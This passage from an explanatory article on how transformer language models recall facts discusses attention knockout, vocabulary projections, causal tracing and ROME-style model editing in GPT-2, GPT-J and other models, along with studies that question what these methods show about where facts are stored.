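A fall in probability doesn't show whether the edge from "by" to "Music" carried "Apple" itself or only the company's identity. It might have carried only a cue, such as the subject being a technology brand, that leads later layers to favour some owners over others. An edge may also carry only part of the support for an answer, since Chughtai and colleagues found that several kinds of head contribute to that support.

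*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads that seem to carry a country's identity. When the model has to name a country's capital, two heads at the last position, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attend mostly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points to the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. For a prompt about France, these heads would pass on "France", and later parts of the model would have to produce "Paris".

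But when the researchers applied the layer-9 head's value and output matrices to the plain embedding of a country, the result still pointed to some capital cities. So the head doesn't only copy the country, but outputs a mixture of the country and its capital. Whether such an edge carries the identity or the answer depends on whether one looks at the vector before or after the head's matrices transform it.

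### Attributes in the subject's vector

Geva and colleagues knew that their curves didn't answer this question, and most of their paper describes other experiments meant to answer it. They argue that the early layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the last subject token, and that attention then extracts the one needed to complete the prompt.

To see what a vector contains, researchers multiply it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

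The attributes rate turns this into a number. For each subject, the researchers retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that mention the subject, and removed common words and very short tokens. That left a set A of about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2. If T is the set of the 50 top-scoring tokens for a vector, then:

attributes rate = (number of tokens in both T and A) / (number of tokens in T)

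Fifty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rates at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last position. The embeddings alone don't account for this, since the best single token in a name scores 19.3% on average in GPT-2, and the average of the name's embeddings scores 4.1%.

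To find which parts of the model add these attributes, Geva and colleagues set the output of either the MLPs or the attention layers to zero at the last subject token, for ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLPs cut the rate by about 88% on average, so a rate of 45% would fall to about 5%. Zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

This is good evidence that the early MLPs are needed to build the attribute-rich vector, but weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. An early MLP might only turn "Beats Music" into a clear representation of one particular company, which later layers use to look up the facts. Cancelling that MLP would then remove the attributes from the vector even though the facts were stored elsewhere. The researchers did find MLP outputs with content that fits the subject. One large contribution to the vector for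 "Beats Music", from the MLP in layer 20, has "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" among its top tokens. But they chose such examples by hand and left counting how common they are to later work.

The attributes rate also counts any related word, even one that doesn't answer the question, so "headphones" would count as much as "Apple". The study therefore needed a separate test for the answer itself.

### Extraction by attention

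That test is the earlier check of whether an attention layer's output at the last position, projected onto the vocabulary, has the model's final answer as its top word. Geva and colleagues call each such case an extraction event, and the extraction rate is the share of prompts with at least one. Blocking the last position from reading the subject in GPT-2 lowered the extraction rate from 68.2% to 30.2% and the average number of layers with an event from 2.15 to 0.51. The events occur in the same upper layers where the subject dip appeared under knockout.

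When the last position could attend only to itself, the extraction rate was 32.9% in GPT-2 and 24.8% in GPT-J. Letting it also attend to the last subject token raised the rates to 44.4% and 34.8%, still far below normal.

MLPs at the last position sometimes produce the answer too. They had an extraction event in 31.3% of GPT-2's prompts. In about a tenth of those prompts, no attention layer had one, as the first case in the table at the start of this section would require.

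If "Apple" were already the top token of the vector at "Music", attention would only need to copy it. Usually it isn't. At the extraction events, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5, compared with first place in the attention output. That still puts it in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the vector does favour the answer, but along with hundreds of other words. (A few very bad ranks could account for much of that average.)

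#### Does extraction need the added attributes?

The researchers tested whether the attention heads need the attributes that accumulate in the subject's vector, or only the subject's identity, which the vector may hold from early on. At the subject positions, they replaced the input to later attention layers with the vectors from layer 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same at the other positions had a weaker effect, which suggests that the vectors there are ready early.

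The result counts against pure identity copying but doesn't rule it out. Later layers might also rewrite the identity in a form that the upper heads can use, and a good part of the extraction still worked with the outdated vectors.

One reason may be that some heads supply the answer from their own weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied each subject token's embedding by a head's value and output matrices and looked at the top ten tokens of the result. These included the correct answer for at least one head in 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". The mappings in GPT-2 are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

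An attention head can both store a fact and carry it. For example, the head can read a vector that represents "iPod", and its weights can turn that into "Apple" as it moves the information to the last position. The edge would appear critical under knockout whether the head did this or simply copied an "Apple" that was already in the vector it read.

### How far to trust the projection

The attributes rate, the extraction rate and the search for heads all project vectors onto the vocabulary with a matrix trained for the model's final layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this projection only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

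An early vector might encode "Apple" in a form that only later layers can convert into a word, and the projection would then miss it. The attributes rate could therefore rise partly because the vectors become easier to project. The researchers reply that the rate is low for the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The sublayer test also helps because it compares vectors at the same layer with and without the early MLPs, although a vector missing ten MLP outputs may itself be harder to project.

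The projection can also show a word that the model doesn't use. A head may write "Apple" at the last position, and a later layer may cancel it. This is less of a worry for extraction events, since the word is by definition the one the model goes on to predict. The knockout result adds some causal evidence, because blocking the subject edges removes many of the events. Together, the experiments make a reasonable case, which the curves alone could not, that attention often delivers the attribute itself in these two models.

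### Causal tracing and the earlier layers

Causal tracing tests where restoring a vector is enough to bring back the answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Meng and colleagues applied it to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise reduced the correct answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring a single vector at the last subject token had the largest effect at layer 15, where it brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs brought back 6.6 points at its peak, in the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. At the last position, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect, with a peak in the window centred on layer 32.

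The headline results of the two methods seem to conflict, because causal tracing points to the layers around 15 to 17 and knockout points to the middle and upper layers.

| | Causal tracing | Attention knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Noise on the subject | Normal prompt |
| Change inside the model | Put back a clean vector or output | Stop the last position from reading the subject |
| Score | How much of the answer returns | How much of the answer is lost |
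| Where the subject matters in GPT-2 XL | Around layers 15–17 at the subject; around 32 for attention at the last position | Middle and upper layers |

Both can be right. Suppose that MLPs in layers 10 to 20 add the owner to the vector at "Music", and that an attention head at "by" reads it at layer 30. Restoring the MLP outputs at "Music" would have its largest effect around layers 10 to 20, while knockout would have no effect there and show a dip around layer 30. Restoring the attention outputs at "by" would also have its largest effect around layer 30. For these attention outputs, the actual results of the two methods roughly agree.

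In this simple model, restoring the whole vector at "Music" would work equally well at any layer from 20 to 29, but the average effect in GPT-2 XL peaks at layer 15. Some useful information may therefore leave the subject earlier than the main knockout dip suggests, or the timing may differ between facts.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a restored vector depends on later MLPs for its effect. They restored the clean vector at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Apparently the MLPs must add something to a low-layer vector before it can bring back the answer, whereas a higher-layer vector already contains enough. Knockout at the last position can't detect this step because it leaves the vectors at the subject unchanged.

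The average also hides exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the first word triggers recall of the manufacturer, and the last word isn't decisive.

### From tracing to storage

To get from vectors to weights, Meng and colleagues edited the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they take the key k\* that the MLP produces at the end of "Space Needle" and search for a value v\* that leads the model to answer "Paris". The new matrix is:

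Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

C summarizes the keys from ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and using C keeps the outputs for other keys nearly unchanged.

On CounterFact, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in GPT-2 XL 100% of the time, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. Edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, near where causal tracing had measured the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

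In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for facts traced to that layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

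They also used a regression to predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors usually change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to the usual layers still worked.

Hase and colleagues got much the same result with three other editing setups, and when they looked only at the roughly 10% of facts that tracing placed in just a few layers. Changing the goal from inserting a false answer to others, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, also made little difference. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in causal tracing itself. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

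Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. An edit at layer 6 might write so much support for "Paris" that it outweighs the support for "Seattle" from layers 16 to 20. The edit's success would then show that layer 6 *can* hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one. They accept that tracing may still correctly identify where vectors carry factual information. In their view, that is a different question from which layer to edit.

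#### Does the objection reach knockout?

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with a removal method, setting MLP outputs at the subject to zero, and it predicted editing success no better than tracing did. The problem therefore isn't limited to restoring vectors in a noisy run, although they did not test attention knockout.

The objection doesn't affect the basic knockout claim, which is about what the last position reads, not about weights. It does apply to anyone who uses the subject dip to decide where to edit. There is little reason to expect knockout to guide that choice better than tracing does, since knockout removes attention edges and these editing methods change MLPs.

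Knockout and editing share one constraint: a change at the subject's position can affect the answer only if a later attention layer reads it. This may explain why ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested in GPT-J except the last, which has no attention layer after it.

The result at layer 25 is more surprising, because an edit there leaves only three attention layers that can read the change, and in the gradient analysis the subject's relevance in GPT-J lasted until about layer 19. The edit seems to work through edges that matter little in ordinary recall, so an edge that looks unimportant in a knockout can still carry a strong enough signal when an edit introduces one. However, ROME changes weights that the model uses at every position, so some of the effect could also arise at "by" itself.

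### When early attention matters more

Choe and colleagues call their zeroing test at the last subject token "knockout". In that test, early attention mattered more than early MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it. The test examines how the model builds the vector at "Music", whereas attention knockout at the last position examines when information moves from that vector to "by".

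They scored this test with a version of the attributes rate that also accepts near-synonyms. Causal tracing also pointed to early attention, but a third test gave a different result. For that test, they chose the one attention layer or MLP whose effects were the most concentrated. In the noisy run, they restored a clean vector but held that layer or MLP at its corrupted output. The table gives the share of the restored effect that this removed.

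| Model | Attention held back | MLP held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter most in all four models, and attention matters least in the two models where it was expected to matter most. Choe and colleagues think the test fails for attention because information gets around a single blocked layer. They may be right, but they infer this mainly from the mismatch between the expected and observed results. The MLPs could instead be recalling the fact after early attention has prepared the input.

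Early attention combines the tokens of the name at this position. Without it, the model's representation at "Music" can't include information from "Beats". To test whether this explains the result, the researchers repeated the causal tracing on 100 prompts with one-token subjects. The Qwen and DeepSeek models still showed the stronger early attention effect, so combining the name's tokens doesn't fully explain it. However, the researchers did not report the zeroing test for these prompts, so the claim that early attention *stores* the facts goes further than the evidence. In all four models, the token right after the subject became more important, which would fit a relay.

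The models don't divide neatly by family either. Among the 17 models that Choe and colleagues tested, Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size each failed to explain the pattern.

### Editing at the last position

Using ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British can also change what the model says about his wife. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from this side effect in *Relation Also Knows*. They ran causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last relation token had an average effect of 2.23%, compared with at most 0.06% at any other position.

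In a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the last relation token, "of", is also the last token of the prompt. Every route to the prediction ends there, so a large effect at that position is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model stores facts about the relation there. It was still a sensible place to try an edit. The edit changed the MLP in layer 36, with an added constraint to protect other subjects.

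| Test in GPT-2 XL | ROME, at the subject | Edit at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| New answer on the original prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New answer on reworded prompts | 96.4% | 71.5% |
| Same relation, other subjects: old answer kept | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Same subject, other relations: old answer kept | 41.1% | 78.5% |

Both edits make the model give the new answer every time, even though they are applied at different positions and in layers far apart. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful edit shows where the model kept the old fact.

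The causal mask helps explain the side effects. The vector at "Reus" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about his citizenship or his wife, so an edit there can't be limited to one of those facts. An edit at "of" can depend on the relation, which the model has already processed by that point. But the vectors at "of" are similar for different people, and an edit meant for Reus tends to change the answers for other subjects too. When Liu and colleagues left out their extra constraint, the share of other subjects whose answers stayed the same fell from 68.6% to 35.1%.
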